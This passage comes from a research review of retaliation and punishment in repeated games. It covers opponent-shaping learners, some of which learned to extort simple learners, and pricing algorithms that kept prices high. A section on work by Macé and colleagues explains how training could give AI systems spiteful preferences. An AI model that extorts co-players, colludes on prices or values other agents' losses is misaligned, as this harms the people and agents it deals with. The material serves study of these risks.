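3. It changes θ₁ to raise this estimate, taking into account that a different θ₁ would also change Δθ₂.

The third step adds a term to the usual update. This term multiplies the effect of the co-player's policy on the agent's reward by the effect of the agent's policy on the direction of the co-player's learning.

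The condition r > c/b shows how this can lead to retaliation. If the agent always defects, its r is zero and its co-player learns to defect. If the agent raises its r above c/b, the co-player's reward favours cooperation, which benefits the agent. A simple learner ignores this later gain, but a LOLA agent accounts for it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round, close to the −1 they would get by always cooperating. Foerster and colleagues put the probability that they played tit-for-tat at 81%, compared with 20.8% for simple learners. When a LOLA agent played a simple learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the simple learner −1.54.

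They then tried a game in which a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Simple learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour.

These LOLA agents had direct access to the numbers defining the co-player's policy, which a real adversary would not reveal. When they had to infer the policy from the co-player's moves, the share of coins in their own colour fell to about 60%. LOLA also assumes the co-player is a simple learner, which is wrong when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) calls this "arrogant" because each agent expects to influence the other without being influenced itself.

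*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) presents a method that needs no access to the co-player's policy. The agent observes a long series of games in which its co-player, a simple learner, updates its policy several times. The agent is trained to maximise its reward over the whole series, so it can learn to accept a loss in one game if this changes the co-player's behaviour in later ones.

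These agents learned to extort simple learners. When two agents trained this way then learned against each other, they became cooperative. The extortioner in the earlier example helps to explain why. It returned cooperation 60% of the time and never forgave, and its r of 0.6 is well above the threshold of one third. Two such extortioners initially earn nothing from each other, but each would gain by cooperating more.

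Learning-aware agents trained with both simple learners and other learning-aware agents came to cooperate with the other learning-aware agents, even if they had started out always defecting. Those trained only with each other kept defecting, because no agent saw another learn during a series of games and so none could discover that its own behaviour influenced others. Meulemans and colleagues also found that LOLA agents cooperated when they predicted only a few of the co-player's updates, but tried to extort each other and earned little when they predicted many.

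In a further test, two agents gathered apples, which grew faster if an agent cleaned a nearby river, and either could attack the other by briefly freezing it. Learning-aware agents got simple learners to attack less and do more of the cleaning. The simple learners also earned more than they did alongside agents trained by other methods. Pairs of learning-aware agents attacked each other even less.

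Weis and colleagues obtained cooperation without dividing agents into simple and learning-aware ones. Their agents played half of their 100-round games against another learner and half against fixed opponents with random policies. They did not know which opponent they faced, so they had to adapt to its moves, which made them as vulnerable to extortion as the agent described earlier. But they also learned to influence other agents that adapted, and ended up cooperating with each other.

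Cooperation gave way to mutual defection when Weis and colleagues trained the agents only against another learner. The same happened when they told the agents whom they were facing, because the agents then no longer needed to adapt to an opponent's moves. Identity information was also harmful in Son and colleagues' experiment, but there it made retaliation harder to learn.

An agent that can shape how others learn may treat them unfairly. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a neural network to decide how an agent should update its policy after each match. The agent sees only its own payoffs and the moves in the match. After 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma, a simple learner was cooperating with this agent in 92.9% of rounds, while the agent cooperated in only 16.4%. When two copies of the agent played each other,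 they cooperated in 99.8% of their final rounds.

Lee and colleagues checked whether the changes in the agent's policy had caused the simple learner to cooperate. They replayed the matches with the agent's policy fixed at its final version, and the simple learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The learner's earlier cooperation had therefore depended on how the agent's policy changed over time, not just on the final policy.

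The same agent also showed that refusing to yield can hurt both players. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. A driver who goes straight beats one who swerves, but both do worst if neither swerves. Using the update rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma, the agent played Chicken against two other trained shapers that kept going straight. It did not give way, and most of these encounters ended in crashes.

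*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that shaping also works on agents built from language models. In one variant of the prisoner's dilemma, the experimenters changed the shaper's payoffs so that it earned the most from mutual cooperation, and every run with a shaper ended in that outcome. This shows that the shaper could influence its co-player, but not that it would cooperate under the usual payoffs.

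### Price wars between pricing algorithms

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found similar behaviour in simulated markets where Q-learning algorithms set prices for competing firms. Keeping the price high counts as cooperation here, and undercutting a rival counts as defection. The algorithms could not communicate, but they could base each price on recent prices. They usually settled somewhat below the monopoly price and well above the competitive price. Prices were still high with three or four firms, but less so.

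Calvano and colleagues tested what kept prices high by forcing one algorithm to undercut its rival for a single period. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), the rival's price then fell, and both prices later recovered. Calvano and colleagues interpret this as a limited punishment followed by a gradual return to cooperation.

A table of estimates is enough to produce such a price war. The table treats each combination of recent prices as a separate situation, and the price with the highest estimate can differ from one situation to the next. After a price cut, it may be a low price. Once both prices are low, it may be a slightly higher one, and so on until prices are back where they began.

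A price war deters undercutting only if it costs the undercutting firm more than the firm gained by cutting its price. Suppose each firm normally earns 10 a period. A firm that undercuts earns 14 once, then 6 and 8 during the price war, and then 10 again. It gains 4 and loses 6, so undercutting does not pay if the firm values later profits almost as much as present ones. If it earned 8 and 9 during the war, it would lose only 3, and undercutting would pay. Prices would fall and recover in both cases, so that pattern alone does not prove that the price war deters undercutting.

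One objection to applying these results to real markets is that the algorithms learn slowly. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that theirs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to finish learning, although prices began to rise much earlier. 300,000 periods would take more than 800 years for firms that set prices once a day, and about seven months for firms that set them once a minute. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) adds that there is no evidence that real firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

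Researchers also disagree about whether the punishment keeps prices high. Economists call collusion genuine if firms keep prices high because undercutting would bring punishment, and spurious if the algorithms have merely failed to discover that undercutting pays. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes one way Q-learning firms can lock in high prices and classes this as spurious collusion. It also cites a 2023 paper by Abada and Lambin that attributes apparent collusion to imperfect exploration.

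High prices can arise without punishment. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak in which firms chose how much to produce. Algorithms with no memory of past actions cut output, and so raised prices, more than algorithms that could have punished a rival. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports a similar finding by Asker and co-authors, who traced high prices to the way Q-learning updates only its estimate for the action just taken. An algorithm may therefore keep avoiding a low price because of an outdated estimate. Banchio and Mantegazza found that high prices can also persist because errors in the algorithms' estimates become correlated.

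According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Calvano and co-authors have since defended their interpretation by citing the response to the forced price cut and the fact that collusion depends on how much weight the algorithms give to future profits. The second point is harder to explain without punishment, since the threat of a price war can deter only an algorithm that gives weight to future profits. Calvano and co-authors distinguish this collusion from spurious high prices, which arise when an algorithm starts with overoptimistic estimates.

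*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* points to a stricter standard for punishment in the theory of repeated games. In Abreu's version, a firm that fails to carry out its part of a punishment triggers a new one, so every firm has a reason to do its part. An algorithm can cut its price after a rival does without meeting this standard.

Evidence from real markets does not settle the dispute. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* cites work by Assad and co-authors, who found signs of algorithmic collusion among German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. But firms seldom disclose how their software works, so researchers cannot tell from high prices whether it had learned to punish price cuts.

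## Why a fixed urge to punish can beat learned punishment

An agent that learns to punish can also learn to stop, because punishing lowers its reward immediately, while any benefit comes later and depends on the offender changing its behaviour. In *Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment*, Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) asked when natural selection favours learned punishment and when it favours automatic punishment. They used evolutionary analysis, simulations of reinforcement learning and experiments with people to study a game between a thief and a victim.

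### A contest between two learners

The thief decides whether to steal, and after a theft the victim decides whether to punish. Suppose a theft moves 2 points from the victim to the thief, and the victim can then pay 1 point to take 4 from the thief:

| | Thief gets | Victim gets |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0 | 0 |
| Theft without punishment | 2 | −2 |
| Theft with punishment | −2 | −3 |

In a single round, punishing leaves the victim with −3 instead of −2. Over many rounds, punishing can benefit the victim, because a thief loses points by stealing if the victim punishes more than half of thefts.

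Suppose both players learn from reward and start by choosing roughly at random. The victim soon learns that punishing a theft leaves it 1 point worse off than letting it go, so it punishes less often. Once it punishes fewer than half of all thefts, the thief does better on average by stealing, so it steals more. The victim then has more chances to learn that punishing loses it a point and doesn't prevent the next theft. It ends up losing 2 points every round.

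Trial and error rarely corrects this. Punishing a thief leaves the victim better off if it prevents more than half a theft in later rounds, but a slow-learning thief may become only 2 percentage points less likely to steal. The victim then saves 0.04 points a round and needs 25 rounds to recover the 1 point it lost by punishing. To learn that punishment works, the victim would have to detect this saving among rewards that vary between 0 and −3.

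A victim that always punishes does better. The thief loses 2 points with every theft and learns to stop, after which the victim rarely has to punish and both get about 0. But a thief can also benefit from being unable to learn. If it always steals, a victim that learns will stop punishing, and the thief gets 2 points a round. If neither player can learn, the thief loses 2 points and the victim 3 in every round. As in the game of Chicken, each player does better if it is the only one that cannot give way.

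Another drawback of rigidity, which Morris and colleagues stress, is that a rigid player cannot adjust to different opponents. Suppose 60% of victims always punish and 40% never do. A thief that always steals averages −0.4 points a round, and one that never steals gets 0. A thief that learns which victims punish and steals only from the others averages 0.8.

### Which side becomes rigid

Morris and colleagues concluded that the balance between flexibility and rigidity depends on the game's learning dynamics. The payoffs above help explain why. Let z be the chance that, when two learners meet, the victim stops punishing before the thief stops stealing. Excluding the rounds they spend learning, the thief averages 2z points a round and the victim −2z.

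Suppose a few rigid players appear in a population of learners. A victim that always punishes gets 0 instead of −2z, so it gains 2z. A thief that always steals gets 2 instead of 2z, so it gains 2(1 − z). The side that usually loses when two learners meet therefore gains more from being rigid.

If victims usually give up first and z is 0.9, a victim gains 1.8 points a round from being rigid, and a thief gains only 0.2, so rigid punishers spread faster than rigid thieves. Once rigid punishers make up more than 9% of victims, thieves that always steal do worse than thieves that learn, and selection removes them. The population ends up with flexible thieves and rigid punishers.

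The reverse happens if z is 0.1, perhaps because thieves learn so quickly that they stop stealing before their victims have learned how much they lose by punishing. Rigid thieves then spread first. Once they exceed 17% of thieves, a victim that always punishes loses more by fighting them than it gains by deterring the rest, so victims remain flexible and put up with theft.

The payoffs also matter. With z at 0.5, rigid thieves start to lose out when rigid punishers make up a third of victims. If each punishment took 10 points from the thief instead of 4, 11% would be enough. Thieves benefit when victims lose more points by punishing. If punishing takes 1 point from the victim, always punishing is better than learning as long as fewer than half of thieves are rigid, but if it takes 3 points, the limit falls to a quarter. These figures hold z constant, although victims would probably also give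 up sooner if they lost more points by punishing.

### Inherited rewards

Natural selection can produce a rigid punisher without removing its ability to learn. *Flexible theft and resolute punishment* (MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman, 2014), an earlier version of the work, simulated Q-learning agents with two kinds of reward. Objective rewards determined how many offspring an agent had. Subjective rewards guided its learning and evolved by natural selection.

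In the example above, a victim might inherit an extra subjective reward of 1.5 for punishing a thief. Each punishment would then bring it a subjective gain of 0.5, even though it still lost a point that counted towards reproduction, so experience would never teach it to stop. A thief might inherit a subjective penalty of 0.5 for stealing. It would still get 1.5 by robbing a victim that never punished, so it could still learn to steal wherever theft was safe.

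MacGlashan and colleagues found that evolution typically gave agents a bias towards punishing thieves that was too strong to unlearn, and a bias against stealing that was weak enough to unlearn quickly. In the later paper, by contrast, the outcome depends on the learning dynamics.

Flexible thieves also help to keep punishers in the population. Among Maynard Smith and Price's retaliators, harmless mice could multiply by chance because nobody attacked them. A flexible thief, however, occasionally tests its victims. If it steals from a punisher in 5% of rounds, the punisher loses an average of 0.15 points a round. Once it discovers that a victim never punishes, it may steal in 95% of rounds, and that victim then loses an average of 1.9 points a round.

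*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general result about inherited goals. When the learning rules themselves evolved, learning aimed only at one's own payoff was unstable in most classical two-player repeated games. An agent can therefore earn more in the long run by learning from something other than its own payoff.

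People behaved similarly in MacGlashan and colleagues' behavioural experiment, where they were flexible about theft but persistent in punishing it. Other evidence also suggests that people do not punish mainly to deter. Jackson, Choi and Gelfand's 2019 review of research on revenge reports that people deciding how severely to punish pay more attention to matching the offence than to preventing another one, and that they take revenge on partners they know they will not meet again. These findings fit an inherited urge to punish, though people could also have learned the habit from others.

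A fixed urge to punish is a disadvantage when the offender does not respond to punishment. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* that persistent punishment can undermine the punisher's own interests, and they propose a method that adjusts punishment instead.

### Revenge as a credible threat

Economists had already asked how a taste for revenge could survive when revenge also harms the avenger. Their usual method, called indirect evolution, separates what people want from what helps them reproduce, much as MacGlashan and colleagues separated subjective from objective rewards. People choose according to their preferences, and selection favours the preferences that lead to the highest material payoffs.

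In *Equilibrium vengeance*, Friedman and Singh (2009) applied this method to a game that two strangers play once. The first player can stay out, which gives both 0, or trust the second. If the second player cooperates, both get 1. If it defects, it gets 2 and the first player gets −1. A second player who cares only about material payoffs would always defect, so the first player should stay out.

Friedman and Singh then let the first player take revenge. Let h be the harm done to a defector and k the cost to the avenger of each point of harm. The avenger also gets a satisfaction of v ln h, where v measures vengefulness, but this satisfaction does not help it reproduce. Its utility after a defection is

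−1 − kh + v ln h,

which is highest when h = v/k. The avenger therefore spends v in total, and the defector is left with 2 − v/k. If v is greater than k, this is less than the 1 that the defector would have got by cooperating.

With k = 0.5 and v = 1, for example, a vengeful player spends 1 point to take 2 from a defector. A partner who knows this will cooperate, so the vengeful player earns 1 and never has to take revenge. A player with no taste for revenge stays out and earns 0. A selfish player's promise to retaliate would not have the same effect, because that player would have no reason to carry it out after a defection.

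### When others cannot see the taste

This advantage depends on whether partners can tell who is vengeful. If they cannot, they treat everyone alike, and a vengeful player loses more whenever someone defects. Players also have an incentive to bluff, because one who looks just as dangerous but is slightly less vengeful gets the same protection and loses less by taking revenge.

Friedman and Singh therefore allowed partners to misjudge people and players to make mistakes. Suppose partners misjudge one person in five, 5% of intended moves go wrong, and k and v are as before. If vengeful people make up about 1.3% to 17% of the population, an equilibrium exists in which only they intend to trust, and partners cooperate only with those who look vengeful. On average, vengeful people earn 0.29 per meeting and the rest lose 0.03.

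Below this range, so few of the people who trust are vengeful that partners defect even against those who look dangerous. Above it, so many are vengeful that partners cooperate even with those who look harmless. Harmless people then also have a reason to trust, and can benefit from a threat they would never carry out. Friedman and Singh found that in the long run, either vengeance disappears and nobody gains from trust, or vengeful and non-vengeful people coexist and both benefit.

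*Carrot or Stick?* (Herold, 2012) shows that among people who interact in separate groups, punishers can survive even when individual tastes are completely hidden. One player decides whether to cooperate, and a second can then punish a defection. The first player does not know whether the second would punish, but adjusts to how common punishers are in the group. Selection acts over many groups, which form at random and later break up.

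Suppose each group has five potential punishers. When the first player cooperates, they lose 1 point and the second player gains 3. When the first player defects, the second can give up 1 point to take 2 from them. Cooperation is then worthwhile for the first player if at least three of the five would punish. If exactly two of the other four are punishers, a fifth person who is willing to punish brings about cooperation and gets 3, while one who is unwilling gets 0. If fewer than two of the others are punishers, a fifth punisher loses 1 point without bringing about cooperation. If more than two are, everyone cooperates and the fifth person's willingness to punish makes no difference.

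Let y be the share of punishers in the whole population. The average advantage of being one is

3 × 6y²(1 − y)² − [(1 − y)⁴ + 4y(1 − y)³].

This is negative when y is below about 27% and positive above it. Punishers therefore either disappear or take over, as Herold found. In one very large population, no single person's taste decides whether others cooperate, so the first term vanishes. Any occasional defections then leave punishers worse off than people who never punish, much as fights with hawks leave retaliators worse off than doves.

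People who reward cooperation can help punishers past this threshold. In the same example, suppose a person can give up 1 point to give a cooperator 2. A rewarder gains when its presence brings about cooperation, but loses points in every group that would have cooperated anyway. Rewarders can therefore spread from small numbers, but they stop spreading at two thirds of the population. A rare punisher would then earn about 0.78 points more than a selfish person, because it often completes the majority needed for cooperation and seldom has to punish. An earlier version, *Carrot or Stick* (Herold, 2010), describes rewarders as a catalyst because they let punishers invade, and the punishers then displace them.

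In the thief-and-victim game, thieves do not need to see a victim's preferences either, because they meet the same victim repeatedly and can learn from its responses. But a thief that expects to rob each victim only once needs some other warning. Hinsch and Komdeur (2017), in *Punish the thief*, found that if owners differ in their willingness to defend their property, and potential thieves can get information about this, selection favours thieves that use it to avoid being attacked. Defending property can then prevent theft, which makes fighting more worthwhile for owners.

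### Harm that does not deter

Retaliation can deter because it depends on what the other player did. Suppose the victim in the first example takes 4 points from the thief in every round, whether or not the thief has stolen. The thief then gets −2 if it steals and −4 if it doesn't. Stealing still leaves it 2 points better off, so the harm gives it no reason to stop.

Biologists call behaviour spiteful if it harms others at a cost to the actor, and Smead and Forber (2019) use this definition for their simulations in *Signals and Spite in Fluctuating Populations*. By this definition, costly punishment that never changes the offender's behaviour can also be spiteful. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) instead define spite by motive, calling an agent spiteful if, at least in some conditions, it intrinsically values frustrating other agents' preferences.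 This includes vengefulness, so a victim with an inherited reward for harming thieves counts as spiteful even if its behaviour deters theft.

The two motives are hard to tell apart while punishment works. They lead to different behaviour when it fails, because an agent that punishes only to deter has no reason to continue once it knows the offender will never change. People also differ in why they punish, as Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) discuss in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*.

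Spite can also spread, at least in small groups, through the effect on relative position that Raihani and Bshary described. Suppose an agent gives up 1 point to make a rival lose 4. In a group of n players, this lowers the rivals' average by 4/(n − 1), so the agent gains relative to that average if there are fewer than five players. In a large group, it loses relative to the average because it falls behind all the rivals it has not harmed. Smead and Forber found that spite could evolve even though it made a population significantly more likely to die out.

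A bonus for winning can also make people resistant to punishment. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) describes a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which players could earn an extra €10 by outcompeting their partners. Some became extortionate, and their partners often responded by defecting, even though this reduced the partners' own earnings. The extortioners had not become more cooperative by the last 19 of the 49 rounds. Excluding the bonus, they earned significantly less than generous players did in a version of the experiment without one. Like a rigid thief, they kept exploiting their partners despite the losses, but the bonus made the exploitation profitable.

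### Training that could produce spiteful AI

Macé and colleagues worry that training could select for spite in AI systems much as evolution selects for vengeance. A spiteful system would be less averse to destructive conflict because it would place some value on the other side's losses. They focus on preferences because these may last longer than other features of an agent's behaviour, since the agent will generally try to preserve them.

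They describe four ways in which training might produce such preferences:

- **Intimidation.** In games like Chicken, opponents may give way to an agent that they believe is willing to accept a crash, and training would reward the preferences behind that willingness.
- **Relative scoring.** If developers keep whichever agent scores highest, harming the others raises an agent's chance of selection even if nobody changes their behaviour in response.
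- **Imitation.** A system that learns from people who retaliate without benefiting may copy the behaviour or infer that people value revenge.
- **Poor generalisation.** A tendency that was useful or harmless in training may become destructive elsewhere.

The last of these could happen even if training appears to end in peaceful cooperation. Suppose every agent cooperates because the others would answer a single defection by defecting forever. Nobody defects, so nobody carries out the threat, and training never penalises its severity. After deployment, one mistake could set off the full punishment.

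The intimidation route also has a problem when preferences are hidden. Macé and colleagues cite work by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showing that selection does not favour preferences about other people's payoffs if nobody can observe them. Herold's groups are a partial exception, because players can respond to how common a taste is. Relative scoring does not require observation, because harming others directly improves the agent's rank.

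These models also differ from neural network training. In MacGlashan and colleagues' simulation, selection could act on an inherited reward function. A developer instead adjusts a network's weights, and a network that behaves harmfully in training may not have acquired a lasting preference for harm. Macé and colleagues say it is unclear whether networks trained with many other agents learn goals that depend on whether those agents get what they want. Even if they do, an early tendency to harm others might disappear before the final goals form. If early tendencies have little effect on those goals, the outcome would depend more on the training objective and on which solutions networks tend to find.

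The remedies Macé and colleagues propose are also untested. They suggest scoring agents on absolute instead of relative performance, replacing some zero-sum games, and filtering vengeful examples out of training data. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* discusses the scoring problem in tournaments where people submit strategies that all play one another. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that such changes might make a system less capable, or lead rivals to offer a less spiteful system worse deals. They expect the second effect to be small because rivals may not be able to tell how spiteful a system is.

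Researchers would also need a test that separates spite from useful deterrence. Macé and colleagues want AI systems to punish uncooperative behaviour in some cases, so counting punishments would not be enough. They suggest examining the reasoning behind a system's punishments, but in 2023 they still considered developing good tests an open problem.

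## Punishment and counter-punishment in groups

In a two-player game, the punisher benefits if the other player reforms. In a group, everyone shares that benefit, so each member does best if someone else does the punishing. Economists study this problem with the public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a common fund that benefits them all.

Suppose four players start a round with 20 points each, and every point put into the fund gives each of the four 0.4 points. A contributed point produces 1.6 points in total, but the contributor gets back only 0.4. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 32 points. If one player keeps its 20 points while the others contribute all of theirs, it ends up with 44 and the others with 24 each. If nobody contributes, they all stay at 20.

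Each contributor may now give up 3 points to deduct 9 from the free rider. If two of them do so, the free rider falls from 44 points to 26, less than the 32 it would have got by contributing. The two punishers fall to 21, while the third contributor still has 24. If the free rider contributes from then on, all three gain 8 points a round, including the one that didn't punish. Benefiting from others' punishment without helping to punish is called second-order free-riding, and if every contributor waits for the others to act, nobody punishes the free rider.

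### What people do when the punished can reply

In laboratory versions of the game, many people pay to punish free riders even when they have nothing to gain. Cooperation flourishes when they can punish but otherwise breaks down. In the early experiments, though, punished players could not retaliate within the same round.

In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) let participants punish those who had punished them, which is called counter-punishment. Cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish. An earlier version, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), reports that cooperation declined whether people stayed with the same partners or played with strangers, and that participants wasted points on confrontations.

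Dreber, Rand and co-authors (2008) found that the option to punish in a repeated prisoner's dilemma increased cooperation but not average earnings, and that the highest earners tended not to punish.

Some people also punish those who contributed, which is called antisocial punishment. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same public goods experiment in 16 cities and found antisocial punishment much more common in some than in others. Researchers disagree about how much of it is revenge. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*, say that it is generally rare in Western countries except as retaliation, but that explicit retaliation cannot explain the levels in cross-cultural experiments. Wolff (2012), in *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation*, points out that in Herrmann and co-authors' data,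 having recently been punished was a very strong predictor of antisocial punishment. Experiments designed to separate retaliation from unprovoked antisocial punishment had found only retaliation, although nobody had run one in a place where antisocial punishment is common.

### When striking back pays

Wolff's model shows how selection could favour counter-punishment. Groups of three play repeatedly. Contributing costs a player 1 point and gives each of the other two 2 points. Punishing costs 0.5 and takes 1.5 from the target, which can then strike back on the same terms. The population contains four strategies:

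- A punisher contributes and punishes anyone who doesn't. Once somebody strikes back, it stops punishing and acts as a conditional cooperator.
- A conditional cooperator contributes as long as at least one other player did so in the previous round, and never punishes.
- A reluctant cooperator contributes nothing until somebody punishes it, then acts as a conditional cooperator.
- A retaliator never contributes and always strikes back.

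A retaliator that meets two punishers loses 3 points to their punishment and 1 more by striking back at both. The punishers then stop punishing it but keep contributing, since each still sees the other contribute. The retaliator therefore loses 4 points once and saves 1 point in every round.

With a 60% chance of another round, a game lasts 2.5 rounds on average, so the retaliator saves 2.5 points and would have done better by contributing. With an 80% chance, it lasts five rounds on average, and the retaliator gains 1 point overall. Retaliators can invade a population of punishers once the chance of another round exceeds 75%. Longer games helped tit-for-tat against defectors, but here they help the defectors, because a player that has deterred others from punishing it can exploit them for longer.

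Retaliation works only because these punishers give up. If they kept punishing, the retaliator would lose 4 points a round to save 1. But each punisher would also lose 2 points a round, 0.5 from punishing and 1.5 from the retaliation, and a player that left the punishing to others would lose nothing.

Punishers can still help cooperation begin. With an 80% chance of another round, conditional cooperators can't spread among defectors until they make up more than a sixth of the population. Punishers can help them pass that point by getting reluctant cooperators to contribute. The punishers may then disappear, leaving a population of half conditional cooperators and half defectors. When another round is less likely and mutation occasionally introduces new strategies, the population cycles. Punishers spread among reluctant cooperators, conditional cooperators do better by not punishing and replace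 them, and retaliators invade once punishers are scarce. Periods of defection tend to last longer than periods of cooperation.

Janssen and Bushman (2008) reached a bleaker conclusion by adding retaliation to existing models of punishment: neither cooperation nor punishment evolved in larger populations once retaliation was possible, according to the Computational Model Library's summary, *Evolution of cooperation, punishment and retaliation*. Wolff objects that they assumed some players retaliate, although selection could not have produced retaliation in the situations they studied. Their model therefore shows how retaliation affects cooperation without explaining why anyone would retaliate.

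### When anyone can punish anyone

Wolff left out antisocial punishment, and most earlier models allowed only cooperators to punish. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) used one such model in *Via Freedom to Coercion* to explain how punishers could become established if players were free to stay out of the game. Rand and Nowak used this optional game but removed the restriction on who could punish.

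Suppose each contributor puts in 1 point and the fund triples it. Each member of a group of cooperators then earns 2 points, each member of a group of defectors earns 0, and a loner, who stays out, always gets 1. Without punishment, the population cycles among the three strategies. Defectors exploit cooperators, loners do better than groups of defectors, and once most players are loners, a few cooperators who meet one another do better than the loners. If cooperators can punish defectors, the cycle stops at cooperation because defectors can no longer invade.

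Rand and Nowak allowed cooperators, defectors and loners to punish any combination of the three, which gives 24 strategies. They calculated how common each would be under 100,000 random sets of payoffs. On average, 34% of players cooperated when no one could punish, 87% when the only punishment allowed was cooperators punishing defectors, and 34% when anyone could punish anyone. Punishment protected whichever strategy was already common. Loners that punished cooperators kept cooperators from invading, and defectors that punished loners kept loners out. Strategies that punished cooperators were about as common (40%) as those that punished defectors (41%).

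Cooperation was most common when punishment was weak. In the settings where more than 65% of players cooperated, each punishment took an average of only 0.11 points from its target, compared with 7.45 across all settings. Everyone would have been better off if all players had stopped punishing, but a player that then resumed punishing potential invaders would have outcompeted the rest. Rand and Nowak therefore regard punishment in their model as self-protection rather than a sacrifice for the group.

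This result depends on who is allowed to punish cooperators. García and Traulsen (2012) found that selection favours cooperation again if defectors can punish cooperators but loners can't. Two online experiments by Rand and Nowak gave some support to the idea that players who avoid a joint project would punish those who take part. People who chose to stay out of an optional game contributed less when they had to play, and they punished high contributors more than other people did. Rand and Nowak call this evidence preliminary, and habits formed in optional games are only one possible explanation for it.

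### Learners among automatic punishers

In these models, selection or imitation spreads fixed strategies. In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) instead placed 10,000 Q-learning agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four nearest neighbours. Two cooperators got 1 each, and two defectors got 0 each. When a cooperator met a defector, the cooperator got −0.1 and the defector got 1.1. Each agent's Q-table recorded how many of the five players in its neighbourhood, including itself, had cooperated.

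In each round, every cooperator had a 20% chance of punishing all the defectors next to it, losing a fixed amount of payoff for each one. The agents did not choose whether to punish, so they could avoid this loss only by defecting or by having no defectors next to them.

Without punishment, about 47% of agents cooperated. When punishers lost little by punishing, this share rose steadily as the penalty increased. When they lost 0.4 points per punishment, however, cooperation fell almost to zero at any penalty up to 0.62, but became common at 0.63.

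The payoffs help explain the jump. Punishing lowers a cooperator's average payoff next to a defector from −0.1 to −0.18. A penalty of 0.63 lowers a defector's average payoff next to a cooperator from 1.1 to 0.97, just below the 1 it would get by cooperating. Cooperating therefore gives the higher payoff among cooperators but not among defectors. If half of an agent's neighbours cooperate, it still gets more per neighbour by defecting (0.49 against 0.41), so cooperation falls at first. It recovers only if some clusters of cooperators survive the decline and grow.

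Chance can affect whether cooperators take over. With a penalty of 1 and a cost of 0.525, cooperators took over in one run, but hardly any remained at the end of another with the same settings. The level of cooperation can also depend on earlier conditions. When Zhao and colleagues raised the cost of punishing step by step and then lowered it, cooperation at the same cost could differ depending on whether the cost was rising or falling.

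In the runs where cooperation recovered, the agents learned a form of retaliation that did not require them to give up any of their own payoff. They cooperated when at least two of the five players in their neighbourhood had cooperated, and defected otherwise.

### Learners that earn a bonus for punishing

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) studied agents that could choose whether to punish. Five agents, each with separate neural networks for playing and punishing, played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, ten rounds at a time. After each round, an agent could punish its own partner (direct punishment), a player from a game it had not taken part in (third-party punishment), or both, depending on the experiment.

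An agent that punished another lost 10 points, while its target lost only 3. No agent would learn to do this without an added reward, so Dasgupta and Musolesi gave a bonus for punishing defectors but not for punishing cooperators. With a bonus of 7 points, the punisher still ended up 3 points worse off, and the agents never learned to punish and did not become cooperative. With a bonus of 12 points, the punisher ended up 2 points better off, and every type of population learned to punish defectors and then to cooperate.

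The smaller bonus did not make agents punish, even though punishers had another possible reward. Every agent had a public reputation score, which rose by 1 when it cooperated and by 2 when it punished a defector, and fell by 1 when it defected and by 3 when it punished a cooperator. In some experiments agents used these scores to choose their partners, so a punisher might have attracted better partners and so recovered the 3 points it lost by punishing.

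With the larger bonus, partner choice raised cooperation somewhat in populations that used direct punishment. It also smoothed out a cycle in which defection rose whenever punishment became rare. In populations with third-party punishment, partner choice slightly slowed the spread of cooperation, perhaps because the agents had more to learn. Agents in all populations learned to pick cooperative partners, but they showed no general preference for punishers.

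These agents learned to punish because it earned them a bonus of 2 points. Punishing also deterred others, but the agents did not discover this. If a developer removed the bonus and the agents kept learning, they would probably stop punishing, since even a loss of 3 points was enough to keep them from starting.

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) also rewarded agents for punishing, but the agents had to learn how to do it. Eight agents at a time moved around a two-dimensional world, where they saw only coloured pixels and earned 4 points for each berry they ate. One kind was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate one, other berries became worth only 1 point to it. The delay made it hard for an agent to learn which berry had caused the loss.

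An agent lost 20 points when it fired its beam, and any agent hit by the beam lost 35. Some experiments had a rule against eating the poisonous berry. An agent that broke the rule was marked with a different colour that the other agents could see but it could not. An agent that hit a marked agent gained 15 points instead of losing 20.

Agents in groups without a rule never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. When a rule forbade eating it, agents first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then got better at hitting marked ones, and only then began to avoid the berry. They learned from the punishment because it was immediate, whereas the poison took effect later. Once they had learned, their group earned more than groups without a rule, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment.

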